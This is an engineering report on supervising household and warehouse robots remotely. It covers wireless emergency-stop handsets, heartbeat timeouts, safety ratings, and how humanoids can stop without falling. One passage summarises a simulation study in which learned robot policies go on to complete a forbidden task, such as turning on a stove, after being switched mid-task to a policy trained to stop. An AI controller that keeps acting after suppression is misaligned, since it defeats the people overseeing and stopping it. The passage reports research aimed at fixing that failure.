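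Supervising only the risky steps seems to take little operator time. Suppose an hour of housework includes six risky steps of one minute each, and the operator joins each one 30 seconds early to get oriented. That takes nine minutes per hour, compared with sixty at Tau, where every robot has its own operator. The robot should also wait for the operator's confirmation before it lifts the pan. Then if the operator is late, the pan stays on the stove and only dinner is affected. This protection is lost if the robot calls the operator after picking up the pan.

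Deciding which steps are risky is harder. Hazards such as hot oil and stairs are easy to list in advance, but folding laundry becomes dangerous only when something unplanned happens, such as a toddler reaching for the robot's elbow. A company could treat any step as risky while a person is within 2 metres. That rule would rarely require an operator in a fenced warehouse zone, but would require one almost continuously in a family kitchen before dinner.

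## How a wireless emergency stop works, for one robot and for a fleet

An attendant who sees a child walking towards the kitchen robot can stop the robot from across the room by pressing a button on a handset. FORT Robotics, a Philadelphia company founded in 2018, makes such handsets and publishes detailed manuals for them. The Robot Report lists Agility Robotics, the maker of Digit, as a FORT customer.

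### From the button to the motors

FORT's basic handset weighs 310 grams and clips to a belt. Its red button works a dual-channel switch, which has two separate contacts, so the electronics can still detect a press if one contact sticks. The handset sends the button's state by radio in a short coded message. The message includes the intended receiver's address and an error-detection code that lets the receiver reject a damaged message. The radio also hops between frequencies, so interference on one channel spoils only some of the messages.

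The receiver is a box on the robot. According to FORT Robotics' *Vehicle Safety Controller Hardware Manual* (2021), the receiver contains two processors that run diagnostics on themselves and each other, so that no single fault should go unnoticed and leave the robot running. The processors control two relays, which are electrically operated switches. The relay contacts stay closed only while the receiver powers them, so they open if it detects a stop condition or loses power.

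The robot's builder connects these contacts to the stop circuit, a loop that must stay unbroken for the motors to run. Clearpath Robotics' *Wireless Stop System*, a set of instructions for research robots, shows the receiver wired into this loop, with a separate USB cable to the robot's computer. A press on the handset can therefore break the loop without involving the learned policy. What the motors do next depends on the stop category and the robot's body. FORT leaves it to the builder to make sure that open relays prevent motion.

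### Treating silence as a stop

IEC's draft standard for wireless machine controls distinguishes an active stop, caused by a received stop signal, from a passive stop, caused by the absence of a valid signal. A handset that could only send active stops would be dangerous, because the receiver could not distinguish a dead battery from an attendant who had no reason to stop the machine.

FORT's handset sends a heartbeat, a message repeated at short, regular intervals. If the messages stop arriving, the receiver treats the link as failed. According to FORT Robotics' *Wireless E-Stop Datasheet*, the default interval is 35 milliseconds and the default timeout is 332 milliseconds, including transmission delay, so the receiver opens its relays after about nine missed messages. A robot walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.46 metres during the timeout, before braking begins.

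The timeout also limits the delay after a press. If someone pushes a steel trolley in front of the robot just as the attendant presses the button, and no stop message gets through, the receiver still opens its relays within about a third of a second of the last valid message. This limit holds whether or not the radio is working, which makes it a much stronger guarantee than a fast average response time.

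However, wireless stops can be very fast on average. *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (2024) timed a wireless emergency stop on a test system that combined a private 5G network with IO-Link Wireless, a short-range industrial radio. The signal took 66.8 milliseconds on average to travel from the button through the controller to the robot. More than 99 percent of stops took less than 99 milliseconds, and the slowest took 113.5 milliseconds. A walking robot would cover 16 centimetres in that time. A slower stop could still happen, so these results don't remove the need for a timeout.

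A shorter timeout would reduce how far the robot travels after losing the signal, but it would cause more false stops. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) describes factory control panels that send heartbeats every 4 to 8 milliseconds, with timeouts typically below 30 milliseconds and sometimes below 10. With the shortest timeouts, a single lost message can stop the machine.

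We can estimate the trade-off for FORT's message rate. If the radio loses each message independently with probability *q*, the chance that a run of at least *k* losses begins at any given message is (1 − *q*)*q*ᵏ. The handset sends one message every 35 milliseconds, or about 103,000 an hour. Multiplying that hourly number by the probability gives the expected number of false stops per hour, if somebody restarts the robot immediately each time.

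| Missed messages before a stop | Distance at 1.4 m/s | False stops per hour, 10% of messages lost | False stops per hour, 30% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 m | 93 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 0.25 m | 0.9 | 175 |
| 7 | 0.34 m | 0.009 | 16 |
| 9 | 0.44 m | 0.00009 | 1.4 |

With 10 percent of messages lost, a robot that stops after three missed messages makes so many false stops that it is useless. Raising the limit to nine reduces false stops to less than one a year, but the robot travels 29 centimetres further before it stops. The last row is probably too optimistic, because real losses come in clusters. A refrigerator that blocks the signal for half a second stops the robot even if the link is perfect for the rest of the day.

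The handset's button light blinks once every three seconds when the signal is strong and once a second when it is weak, according to FORT Robotics' *Wireless Emergency Stop Hardware Manual* (2021). An attendant who notices the faster blinking can step closer before the robot loses the signal and stops.

Heartbeats show that the handset is working, but not that anyone is holding it. FORT suggests that customers can also station handsets around a site, and a handset on a shelf sends the same messages as one in an attendant's hand. An enabling switch, or dead-man's switch, avoids this problem by stopping the machine as soon as the user's thumb comes off it. McMaster-Carr's *Choosing an Electrical Switch* recommends wireless versions for people who program or service machines. They suit a ten-minute repair inside a robot's work area better than an eight-hour shift watching a robot fold towels,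 because the user has to keep a thumb on the switch the whole time.

### "Designed to meet" SIL 2 and certified to SIL 3

FORT Robotics describes the stop function of its basic handset as "designed to meet" SIL 2 and PL d, which is the manufacturer's own claim. In January 2026 it launched the Wireless E-Stop Pro, which it says an outside body has certified to SIL 3. The limit on dangerous failures is ten times stricter at SIL 3 than at SIL 2, but the outside check of the evidence may matter more to a customer.

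The Pro has a range of 200 metres, the same as the 2.4 GHz version of the basic handset, but the basic handset's 900 MHz version reaches 2 kilometres with a clear line of sight. Neither safety rating limits how often the robot stops for no reason. A receiver that opened its relays every five minutes would be useless, but it could still meet SIL 3, because a false stop doesn't count as a dangerous failure of the stop function. A false stop may still be dangerous, for example when a humanoid is carrying hot oil.

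### The draft second edition of IEC 62745

The IEC draft would replace the 2017 first edition of IEC 62745. The committee circulated the draft in November 2025 and closed the vote on February 20, 2026. Publication is forecast for June 2027, and the text may still change before then.

The draft requires an automatic stop, which begins without anyone pressing anything, and a passive stop whenever the handset stops transmitting. When the link returns, the machine must not resume hazardous motion until someone takes a deliberate action, such as releasing a control and pressing it again. The receiver must also get a neutral message, in which no motion command is active, before it responds to any command that could cause such motion. Without these rules, an operator who changed a dead battery while leaning on the joystick could set the robot moving.

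Each safety function must meet at least SIL 1 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1, or PL c with a comparable two-channel design. A hardware fault tolerance of 1 means that one hardware fault must not disable the function. FORT is targeting a higher level for its basic handset. A certificate at the minimum level would therefore give a buyer less assurance than one for the Pro.

A note in the draft also rules out a wireless button as a machine's only means of emergency stop. The handset helps only the person who has it, so a visitor whose sleeve is caught in the gripper needs a button on the robot, or at least on a nearby wall. On a home humanoid, a button on the back would serve as the second means, but a person would have to come within reach of the arms to press it.

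### How often a damaged message may get through

Radio noise can change bits in a message, and the error-detection code will occasionally fail to catch the change. The draft limits how often this may happen with the formula

Λ = *R* × *ν* × *b*

Here *R* is the probability that an error in a message goes undetected, *ν* is the number of safety messages per hour, *b* is the number of receivers listening, and Λ is the number of undetected errors per hour. Λ must stay below 1 percent of the dangerous-failure rate the designer specified for the function.

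For a handset that sends a message every 35 milliseconds, *ν* is 3,600 ÷ 0.035, or about 102,857. Suppose it controls 12 receivers and the limit on dangerous failures is 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 2. Undetected errors may use 1 percent of that, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, so

*R* < 10⁻⁸ ÷ (102,857 × 12) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁵

This is over a million times stricter than the limit of 10⁻⁸ per message that the draft accepts as one way to meet its general requirement for data transfer. At SIL 3, the limit would be ten times lower still.

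A good error-detecting code can meet this requirement. FORT's receiver uses a 32-bit code, and a completely scrambled message would pass a check of that length about once in 4 billion times, a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. That would be far too often if every message arrived scrambled, but most damaged messages have only a few wrong bits. Designers following the draft must assume that one bit in a thousand is wrong unless they can prove a lower rate. Suppose a message has 128 bits and the code catches every error of up to seven bits. About one message in 800 billion would have eight or more wrong bits, and the code would miss only about one in 4 billion of those, so *R* is roughly 3 × 10⁻²².

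The formula also tends to overestimate the risk for a stop button, because if the receiver misreads "pressed" as "not pressed" once, the next message corrects it 35 milliseconds later. For a well-designed handset, random radio errors are a small part of the danger, and a welded relay or a wiring mistake deserves more of the engineer's attention.

### One button for many robots

One of FORT's basic handsets can stop several machines, and several handsets can stop one machine. A system can include up to three devices with the 2.4 GHz version and typically up to 12 with the 900 MHz version. FORT Robotics' *Wireless E-Stop*, a product listing, gives the larger limit as one button for up to 11 machines. The exact number depends on the customer's safety analysis and on how short the timeout has to be, presumably because the devices share radio time.

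Other products differ in how many machines or personal devices they support. OEM Off-Highway's *FORT Robotics Introduces Safe Remote Control Pro* describes a handheld controller with a stop button that pairs with up to 30 machines. Cattron's *Wireless Emergency Stops* describes a system that links up to five personal devices. Conductix advertises that its RadioSafe system can stop and restart an unlimited number of automated vehicles at once. The system's range reaches 2 kilometres on ski lifts.

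| System | Range | Devices | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORT basic handset, 2.4 GHz | 200 m | Up to 3 in total | Designed to meet SIL 2 |
| FORT basic handset, 900 MHz | 2 km | Typically up to 12 in total | Designed to meet SIL 2 |
| FORT Safe Remote Control Pro | 100–300 m by Bluetooth | Up to 30 machines | Stop button certified to SIL 3 |
| Cattron | 100 m | Up to 5 personal devices | Certified to SIL 3 |
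| Conductix RadioSafe | Up to 2 km | Unlimited vehicles | Certified to SIL 3 |

The number of receivers can't be literally "unlimited" under the draft's formula, because the permitted error per message falls as receivers are added. With 1,000 receivers and FORT's message rate, the permitted error is about 10⁻¹⁶ per message at SIL 2, which a strong code could still meet, as the example above suggests.

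A bigger problem is deciding which robots a button should stop. With one button for 11 machines, the attendant doesn't have to decide which robot to stop, but also can't stop just one. If one humanoid is about to walk into a colleague, pressing the button also stops ten others, some of which may be in the middle of a step or holding a heavy tote. Stopping wheeled robots this way loses a few minutes of work, but stopping robots that can fall may remove one hazard and create several others.

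Giving each robot its own handset avoids this, but then the attendant has to grab the right one. The draft requires measures, such as unique addresses, to ensure that a command affects only the intended receiver. It also requires an automatic stop if the system detects a fault in those measures. Unique addresses don't help if the attendant picks up the handset for robot 4 when they mean to stop robot 7. A stop-all button is probably the better default wherever stopping is harmless, since people choose badly in a hurry.

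With a second safety command, a site could stop only the dangerous robot and slow the rest to a crawl. FORT Robotics (2023) announced an Endpoint Controller that can exchange two different safety commands with up to 30 machines, and listed stopping, pausing and crawling as examples of what a fleet might do. For humanoids, this would be an improvement only if their slow gait were at least as stable as their normal one.

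### Many buttons, and false stops across a fleet

Several people can each carry a handset that stops the same robot. If any handset stops transmitting, the robot makes a passive stop. McMaster-Carr describes the same arrangement for enabling switches, where the machine stops if any one person lets go.

Sharing handsets across a fleet multiplies false stops, because one lost link stops every robot. Suppose each handset loses its link once in 100 hours. Seven robots with one handset each would have a total of seven robot stops per 100 hours. If the seven robots instead share five handsets, forming a 12-device system, each of the five link losses stops all seven robots, for a total of 35 robot stops. The handset's battery lasts up to 12 hours, so one person who forgets to charge it overnight can halt the whole group near the end of a shift.

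Crowded radio bands can slow a wireless emergency stop. Kraus (2026), who manages safety products at the networking company HMS, writes in *Safety Integration in Mobile Machines* that on ordinary factory Wi-Fi, devices share the airwaves, vehicles roam between access points, and delays run well above 100 milliseconds. Kraus adds that repeated communication losses stop the machines unnecessarily and that poor network quality forces engineers to set longer timeouts. Adding robots to a fleet can therefore make every robot in it slower to stop.

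Moving between radio cells is a particular difficulty for robots, because if changing cells takes longer than the timeout, the robot will stop at the boundary every time it crosses. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) covers an emergency stop mounted on a robot that moves between cells.

FORT Robotics offers a long-range version of Bluetooth for crowded sites. The company says it transmits at ten times the power of a typical Bluetooth module, and mentions humanoids among the machines that need such links. It also says that customers can run many systems close together with minimal interference, but it gives no rate of false stops. A warehouse manager would benefit from measuring that rate during the busiest hour, because staff who repeatedly have to restart the same robot may look for a way around the stop system.

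Interference can also be deliberate. Jamming blocks the heartbeats and causes a passive stop, so a jammer can halt a fleet but can't easily keep it moving. Forged or replayed messages are more worrying, since they could in principle pass for genuine heartbeats or start a machine that should stay still. An error-detection code protects against noise, but an attacker may be able to calculate a valid code, so the system must also check who sent the message and whether it is fresh. The draft standard includes cybersecurity requirements and grades protection against both jamming and replay.

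### A stop from another city

All of these radios are meant for someone on or near the site. Even a 2-kilometre range would not cover San Francisco, and walls reduce it. An operator at Tau's facility, or a 1X Expert in another city, has to send a stop command over ordinary networks, which may include an office network, the internet and the customer's Wi-Fi.

Engineers can make such a stop trustworthy over unreliable networks by treating the whole path as a black channel. They assume it may lose, delay, repeat or damage any message, and they put all the checks in the devices at the two ends. Each safety message carries a sequence number and an error-detection code, and the receiver stops the machine if no valid message arrives in time. A bad network therefore causes more stops, but it shouldn't prevent one that is needed. Kraus describes two standard protocols, CIP Safety and PROFIsafe, that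 can support SIL 3 over Wi-Fi in this way.

The receiver also has to check how old each message is. If an overloaded router delays every message by two seconds, heartbeats still arrive every 35 milliseconds and the link looks healthy, but a press of the stop button reaches the robot two seconds late. A protocol can detect this delay by timing a reply or by including the sending time in each message.

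Companies already sell certified equipment of this kind. The certification body exida has certified FORT's Endpoint Controller to SIL 3 for commands over Wi-Fi or Ethernet, and FORT advertises it for managing machines "on- or off-site". HMS sells Safe2Link, a device that connects mobile robots to a factory's safety system. *Safe2Link System Enhances Mobile Robot Safety and Control* (Leonida, 2025) reports that the device has TÜV certification to SIL 3. FORT also makes a circuit board that can send safety commands over almost any internet-protocol network, according to *FORT's NSC sends commands to robots wirelessly* (The Robot Report, 2022), but the company says only that the board is designed to meet SIL 2.

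No maker of these products publicly claims certification for a stop sent over a mobile phone network or the open internet. The black-channel method doesn't rule out such certification, and a certificate for Ethernet might cover a longer path if the customer's safety analysis supports it. It is unclear whether anyone has obtained this approval for a robot. FORT Robotics (2026) announced in May that it had bought Mapless AI, whose technology lets one remote operator supervise several vehicles, but it gave no safety level for the long-distance link.

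The closest case is Vay's remotely driven cars, which use redundant mobile networks. Vay's *Background information on the TÜV SÜD endorsement* describes more than a year of testing, after which TÜV SÜD, a German testing organisation, concluded that the system sufficiently met the functional safety and cybersecurity requirements for this use. TÜV SÜD assessed the whole service for a test permit in Hamburg and didn't assign a SIL to the stop command. If the networks fail, the car stops itself. Vay says the car reaches a safe state "within milliseconds", which must refer to when it begins to respond, because a moving car can't stop that fast.

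Even with a certified long-distance stop, a robot could keep moving for some distance after the link failed. If an operator's messages usually took 250 milliseconds to arrive from abroad, as those of Waymo's overseas staff do, FORT's default timeout of 332 milliseconds would leave so little margin that the robot would keep stopping. With a one-second timeout, the robot could walk 1.4 metres before it began to brake. The certificate would confirm that this limit holds, but the customer would still have to decide whether 1.4 metres is acceptable in a kitchen.

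### Where the safety rating ends

A remote operator's command may well reach the robot through its main computer, which also runs the learned policy. FORT's receiver can accept a stop from that computer and can also open its relays if the computer sends no heartbeat for 500 milliseconds. The heartbeat check is off by default, and according to FORT's manual the message is "not safety rated", because it depends on the customer's software. These are the same relays that open when someone presses the handset, but a remote operator's stop command could get stuck in a frozen program while another part of the software kept sending heartbeats.

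In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Siemens put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres, with an emergency stop button and a light curtain that detects anyone entering through the open side. A safety controller receives both signals and sends the robot a stop command over a local wireless link, using the PROFIsafe safety protocol. If the link fails, a timeout stops the robot, and a person has to reset the system before it moves again.

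For a comparable Siemens system, the calculated rate of dangerous failures is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for detecting the button press and 5 × 10⁻⁹ for processing it, both far below the SIL 3 limit. The command then goes to the G1's own computer, which isn't safety-rated. Ding and colleagues could not assign a failure rate to the rest of the path, so they don't claim that the complete stop meets SIL 3. They could have used relays to cut the motor power instead, as in the Siemens system, but then a walking robot would fall.

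### When the link fails for everyone

Passive stops are based on the assumption that stopping is safe. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for remotely driven cars that brake to a standstill when they lose their connection. They simulated hundreds of cases in which a human driver was following such a car, using starting positions and speeds from drone recordings of an urban road. Any immediate, substantial braking produced high collision rates. The driver behind cannot foresee a lost connection the way they can a red light or a pedestrian.

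Braking more gently gives the driver behind more time but makes the car travel further with nobody in control. Brettin and colleagues discuss a proposal from the Technical University of Munich in which the operator always keeps a clear corridor ahead long enough for the car to stop in. They point out that someone hidden from view can still step into it. A robot company could borrow the idea by letting the robot start a risky movement only when it can end that movement safely on its own.

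A network failure can also affect a whole fleet at once. The safety blog post *Vay deployment of tele driven cars* (2024) asks whether a large outage, for example after an earthquake, would strand all the cars in traffic lanes, where they would block emergency vehicles. Home robots would be less likely to block emergency vehicles, but hundreds of them might stop at once, in hallways and beside stoves, and the outage would cut off every operator who could have helped.

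A local handset would keep working through such an outage, because its radio link doesn't use the internet. Kraus also recommends combining a fast stop on site with a slower one from further away for factory vehicles. Tau already requires an adult to stay for the whole visit. A handset would give a rated stop to that adult, who can see the robot and hear the child.

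## What the robot's body does when it is told to stop

A stop signal can cut the power to an arm bolted to a bench and let the brakes hold its joints still. A walking humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so the same signal can make it fall. Even when a stop command arrives on time, the robot still has to bring itself to a safe state.

### How Agility changed Digit's stop

The third generation of Agility Robotics' Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but said that "if there were communication issues with the robot it would fall". A radio fault, which would only stop a conveyor, could therefore make a humanoid fall over.

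In 2025, Agility Robotics announced safety upgrades to its humanoid robot Digit, including a category 1 stop that is triggered when communication is lost or somebody presses a stop button. The motors keep their power until the robot has come to a halt without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The upgrades also included a stop button on the robot, another on a wireless pendant, and an onboard safety controller, separate from the main control system, that can step in if the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision.

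The onboard controller's safety functions meet PL d, as The Robot Report also notes. It is unclear whether this rating covers the software that moves Digit's legs while the robot slows down. For example, a PL d controller could reliably cut power two seconds after a button press, but that alone would not ensure the robot was stable by then.

Agility did not think these changes were enough to protect people nearby, and it kept every robot it deployed behind physical barriers. At a 2025 trade show, Melonee Wise said of the rest of the industry that "we don't even have the basic" red button that stops a robot. Tech Briefs (2025) reports that Wise listed the robot's safety responses and its control of the load among seven unsolved problems. A humanoid has to touch things to do its job, so it can't stay safe by keeping its distance from everything, as warehouse vehicles can.

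The next version, Digit 5, is supposed to work without barriers. It detects people nearby and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said a warehouse could not put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. Agility plans to ship Digit 5 in 2027 with a FORT pendant that lets a person on site stop it, according to Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026).

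Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours. This is useful evidence about their reliability, but it provides little information about how they stop beside a person, because the barriers kept people away.

### Where the foot has to land

A simple model shows why a walking robot can't just freeze. Treat the robot as a single mass at a constant height *z*, balanced on a weightless leg. Let *x* be the horizontal position of the mass and *p* the point where the foot pushes on the floor. Gravity accelerates the mass away from that point:

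*ẍ* = (*g*/*z*)(*x* − *p*)

Write *ω* for √(*g*/*z*). The robot comes to rest over its foot only if the distance between them shrinks as *d*e^(−*ωt*). The mass then starts with speed *v* = *ωd*, so the foot has to be a distance

*d* = *v*/*ω* = *v*/√(*g*/*z*)

ahead of the mass. Roboticists call this place the capture point. If the foot lands short of it, the robot topples forwards over the foot. If the foot lands beyond it, the robot rocks back.

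A robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres high has an *ω* (the square root of gravity divided by that height) of about 3.3 per second. If it walks at 1.4 metres per second, its capture point, where it must place its foot to come to a stop, is 0.42 metres ahead of its centre of mass. A foot under the body doesn't reach that far, so the robot has to take a step before anything cuts the power.

If the robot's toes reach 15 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass, it can stop without taking a step only when walking slower than about 0.5 metres per second. At the 0.2 metres per second suggested earlier for carrying hot oil, the capture point is 6 centimetres ahead, still within the foot. Walking slowly therefore makes stopping easier and gives the operator more time.

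The robot also has to step quickly. If it keeps pushing on the floor at the same point, the distance from that point to the capture point grows as e^(*ωt*) and doubles every 0.21 seconds. Over a 0.3-second round trip, like the one to Waymo's US staff, the 0.42 metres would grow to about 1.1 metres, which is too far for this robot to step. Software on the robot therefore has to place the foot, even when a remote operator requests the stop.

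### Planning a stop in the middle of a step

A stop command can arrive at any point in the walking cycle, so engineers can't rely on one prerecorded stopping motion. *Emergency Stop Algorithm for Walking Humanoid Robots* (Morisawa, Kajita and colleagues, 2005) describes a planner that starts from the robot's current motion and computes paths for the centre of mass and for the point where the feet push on the floor. That point has to stay within the feet on the ground, and the motion has to end with the robot standing still. The planner uses a simple pendulum model with an exact solution, so the calculation is fast enough to do while the robot is walking.

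The planner treats stopping as part of walking, so a stop requires working motors, an accurate estimate of the robot's motion and somewhere to put the foot. In the kitchen, the capture point, where the robot must step to come to rest, might be where the child is standing.

Ding and colleagues found the same difficulty in their Siemens work area. A Unitree G1 with both feet down can slow quickly, but with one foot in the air it generally has to finish the step. Stopping too abruptly can also disturb the robot more than its balance controller can correct. A faster stop is usually safer for an industrial arm, but beyond a certain limit, braking a humanoid harder makes it more likely to fall.

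The G1 took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop once it had received the command. Detection and communication brought the worst case to about 1.1 seconds. Engineers use that figure to decide how far from the hazard to put a light curtain, with the formula

*S* = *KT* + *C*

where *K* is a person's assumed approach speed, *T* is the total stopping time and *C* allows for how far a hand or arm could reach through before the curtain detects it. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, *KT* alone is 1.76 metres, longer than the shorter side of the work area. If the robot is walking towards the curtain, its own movement adds to the distance.

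Ding and colleagues also broke the communication link 12 times, using four methods. Each time, the robot ended up standing within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but by the earlier calculation for the pan of oil, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 percent. The robot's task also involved nothing heavier than a one-inch cube.

A standing G1 still needs its software, sensors and battery to stay upright, so a humanoid that has stopped successfully can fall a minute later.

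### Why the moment of the command matters

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Siemens, examines when a G1 humanoid can safely make an emergency stop. The stopping routine moves the robot into an upright stance with its arms in a default posture. A moment counts as safe if the robot can reach this position within a time limit without falling, hitting anything it shouldn't or exceeding its joint limits.

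Researchers tested the stop routine by recording the robot as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it elsewhere and released it. They copied moments from these recordings into a simulator and triggered the stop from each one. About 28 percent of the uniformly sampled moments were unsafe times to stop. Most of the failures were collisions rather than falls. The legs stayed still, but the arms hit something as they moved to the default posture, because the routine had no information about the surroundings.

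The dangerous moments were mainly when the robot was picking up or putting down the object. This is a problem for remote stops because an operator is especially likely to press the button when the robot's hands are close to something. The 28 percent figure applies to one task and one stopping routine, though, and a routine that kept the arms still might avoid many of these collisions.

Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a stop would succeed, so that the robot could stop before reaching a state from which stopping would fail. At the most cautious setting they reported, the network correctly classified 99.4 percent of unsafe moments but only 62 percent of safe ones, so a robot that stopped at every warning would repeatedly interrupt its work unnecessarily. On five new runs with the real robot, a version of the network correctly classified 94 percent of unsafe moments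 and 70 percent of safe ones.

Detecting more than 99 percent of unsafe states is not enough to show that a system satisfies SIL 2, although the paper argues that it is. If the robot enters one unsafe state an hour and the network misses 0.6 percent of them, it misses 0.006 an hour, which is 6,000 times the SIL 2 limit for dangerous failures. This calculation also assumes that the network is as accurate in use as in the test. When floor friction was increased in simulation, the share of unsafe moments caught by one version of the network fell from 89 to 75 percent. A home robot might encounter that change when it moves onto a rug.

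Predicting failed stops is still useful to engineers designing the robot. If the network predicts that a stop will fail while the robot is reaching into a cupboard, they can change the stopping routine or have the robot withdraw its arm first.

### Sitting down, sinking and dropping

Four-legged robots are easier to keep upright, but they too can fall when the power goes off. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes two stops that programmers can choose between for the company's four-legged robot, Spot. "Cut" removes power from the motors immediately, while "settle then cut" makes Spot try to stop and sit down first. The company's *Robot Services* warns that an abrupt cut makes the robot drop, and recommends having it sit first where possible.

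Both stops use a service that Boston Dynamics describes as "software-implemented", with no safety integrity level (SIL) or performance level (PL). A controlling computer has to check in regularly by answering a new numerical challenge each time, so it can't just repeat an old message. If the computer misses a check-in, Spot turns off its motors. The programmer chooses how long Spot waits, up to 65,530 seconds (about 18 hours) for the main connection. Since software version 3.3, customers can also run Spot without this service.

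A newer service lets users specify a series of responses for when the robot loses contact. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, Spot records the event after 10 seconds, starts returning automatically after 15, shuts off its motors after 25 and turns itself off after 60. This might suit an inspection robot in an empty plant. A robot near a child needs to stop or back away much sooner, and retreating along a hallway may be more dangerous than sitting down.

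The rear stop button on Rainbow Robotics' four-legged RBQ puts the joints into high damping, in which they resist movement but no longer accept commands. The robot may sink to the floor, according to the company's *Emergency Stop Procedures*. Sinking gives people more time to move away than a sudden drop would, but the robot can't control where it settles or step away from someone's foot.

The emergency button in RBQ's app cuts power to all the motors, which is more likely to make the robot collapse than the gentler stop available to someone standing beside it. The person using the app may also have a worse view of the robot. The manual warns that the legs don't lock afterwards, so the robot can slide or roll on a slope. It also tells users to allow up to about a metre for safety stops on flat ground, and more on uneven floors.

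AgiBot's instructions for its X2 humanoid rely on someone nearby to support the robot, which a remote operator can't do. For an immediate stop, the user switches to zero-torque mode, in which the motors no longer hold the joints. For a normal shutdown, the *2.4 Shutdown Guide* tells the user to hold the robot by its rear handle or rest its back against a chair so that it doesn't fall in this mode.

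| Robot and stop | What the body does | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, category 1 | Halts under control, then loses power | PL d for the onboard controller's safety functions |
| G1 in the Siemens work area | Halts and keeps balancing | None for the robot's own part |
| Spot, settle then cut | Stops, sits and loses power | None given; ordinary software |
| Spot, cut | Drops | None given; ordinary software |
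| RBQ, rear button | Resists movement and may sink to the floor | None given |
| RBQ, app button | Loses motor power and may slide or roll | None given |
| X2, zero torque | Goes limp and may fall | None given |

Even without a rating, Spot's software may sit the robot down successfully thousands of times. But a customer who relies on it to protect people would need evidence of how often it fails, including when the computer running it has a fault.

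### What the hands should do

A robot's legs and hands may need to respond differently to the same stop command. A kitchen robot holding a pan of hot oil should keep its grip, but if its hand has caught a child's finger, it should open.

Even if the robot keeps hold of the pan, the oil may spill. If the robot slows from 1.4 metres per second to a stop in half a second, it decelerates at 2.8 metres per second squared. Under steady braking, the surface of the oil would tilt by about 16 degrees, because the tangent of the angle is the deceleration divided by *g*. In a pan 28 centimetres wide, the oil would rise about 4 centimetres at the front edge, and the first slosh could go higher. Stopping over a full second would halve the rise to 2 centimetres but lengthen the stopping distance from 35 to 70 centimetres. The robot could also tilt the pan to compensate, if its arms still have power.

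A learned policy can make matters worse by continuing a task after someone tries to suppress it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, using simulated tabletop chores such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. The original policy began a task, and partway through the researchers replaced it with a version trained not to do that task. They call this a takeover, though no person takes control.

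The switch happened either ten control steps after the gripper began to close, or halfway between that point and the end of the task. Every method started from matching states, so differences in the results came from the policies, not from easier starting positions.

One version, trained to return the arm to its home position, never turned on the stove when it controlled the robot from the beginning. It turned on the stove 97.5 percent of the time when it took over early in the task, and every time when it took over midway. A test that only checked whether the robot would start a forbidden task would not have detected this.

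Liu and colleagues' own method, called SAFI, teaches the policy to hold still. They take demonstrations of the forbidden task and replace each arm movement with a command not to move, but leave the gripper commands unchanged. The policy trains on these edited demonstrations and on ordinary demonstrations of the other tasks. It learns to hold still throughout the forbidden task, including after the robot has picked something up.

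| Policy in control after the switch | Completed the forbidden task | Recorded a drop or fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| NPO-RT, trained to disfavour the forbidden actions | 31.9% | 19.9% |
| GradDiff, trained away from the forbidden demonstrations | 11.7% | 27.5% |
| Refusal FT, trained to return home | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| SAFI, trained to hold | 1.3% | 0% |

Some results were much worse than the averages. Refusal FT never finished putting the bottle on the rack in the mid-task trials, so a count of completed tasks would have scored those trials as perfect, but 65 percent of them involved a drop or fall. The count of drops and falls may also include some ordinary placements, because in one group of tasks all the original policy's incidents came in successful runs that ended with the item touching the basket.

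A policy trained only on moments before the grasp still finished the forbidden task in 100 percent of switches in one group of tasks and 98.7 percent in another. It apparently learned not to begin the task, but not what to do once it was holding something. SAFI preserved most of the robot's other skills, with success rates of 93 to 97 percent on permitted tasks.

The researchers chose tasks on which a simple scripted hold already worked, and the script kept objects closer to their original positions than SAFI did. The results therefore don't show that a home robot needs SAFI to obey a stop command. If the command can bypass the policy, conventional software that freezes the arm and maintains the grip may be simpler and better. SAFI is more useful when the policy itself has to detect that it shouldn't continue.

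The study was also limited to simulation, an arm that didn't have to balance on legs, and tasks where holding was acceptable. Even there, the hold could weaken. When the researchers doubled the observation time for one bowl task, the share of runs in which the gripper still touched the bowl fell from 72.5 to 32.5 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that future policies learn to withdraw from contact or put objects down, as a robot holding the pan of hot oil would need to do.

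### What has to be on the robot

A remote stop works only if the robot can finish stopping without further help from the operator. The robot must detect a lost heartbeat and begin the stop itself. It also needs enough battery power to take the last step and reach a posture that doesn't need power, such as sitting. RBQ may cut motor power when its battery is low, so a robot carrying hot liquids should put them down well before its battery gets that low.

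Software outside the learned policy should control the stop, because otherwise the policy that caused the danger could also interfere with the response. But the stopping software will probably still use the robot's balance controller, which can fail too. If that controller is making the arms thrash, commanding a gentle halt through it may be useless, and cutting the power may be the least bad option even if the robot falls.

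The robot therefore needs both a controlled stop and a way to cut power that doesn't depend on the balance controller. The controlled stop should be the default, including when the link fails. A safety controller could cut the power if the robot keeps moving dangerously after a set time, but it shouldn't do so merely because the robot is making small movements to keep its balance.

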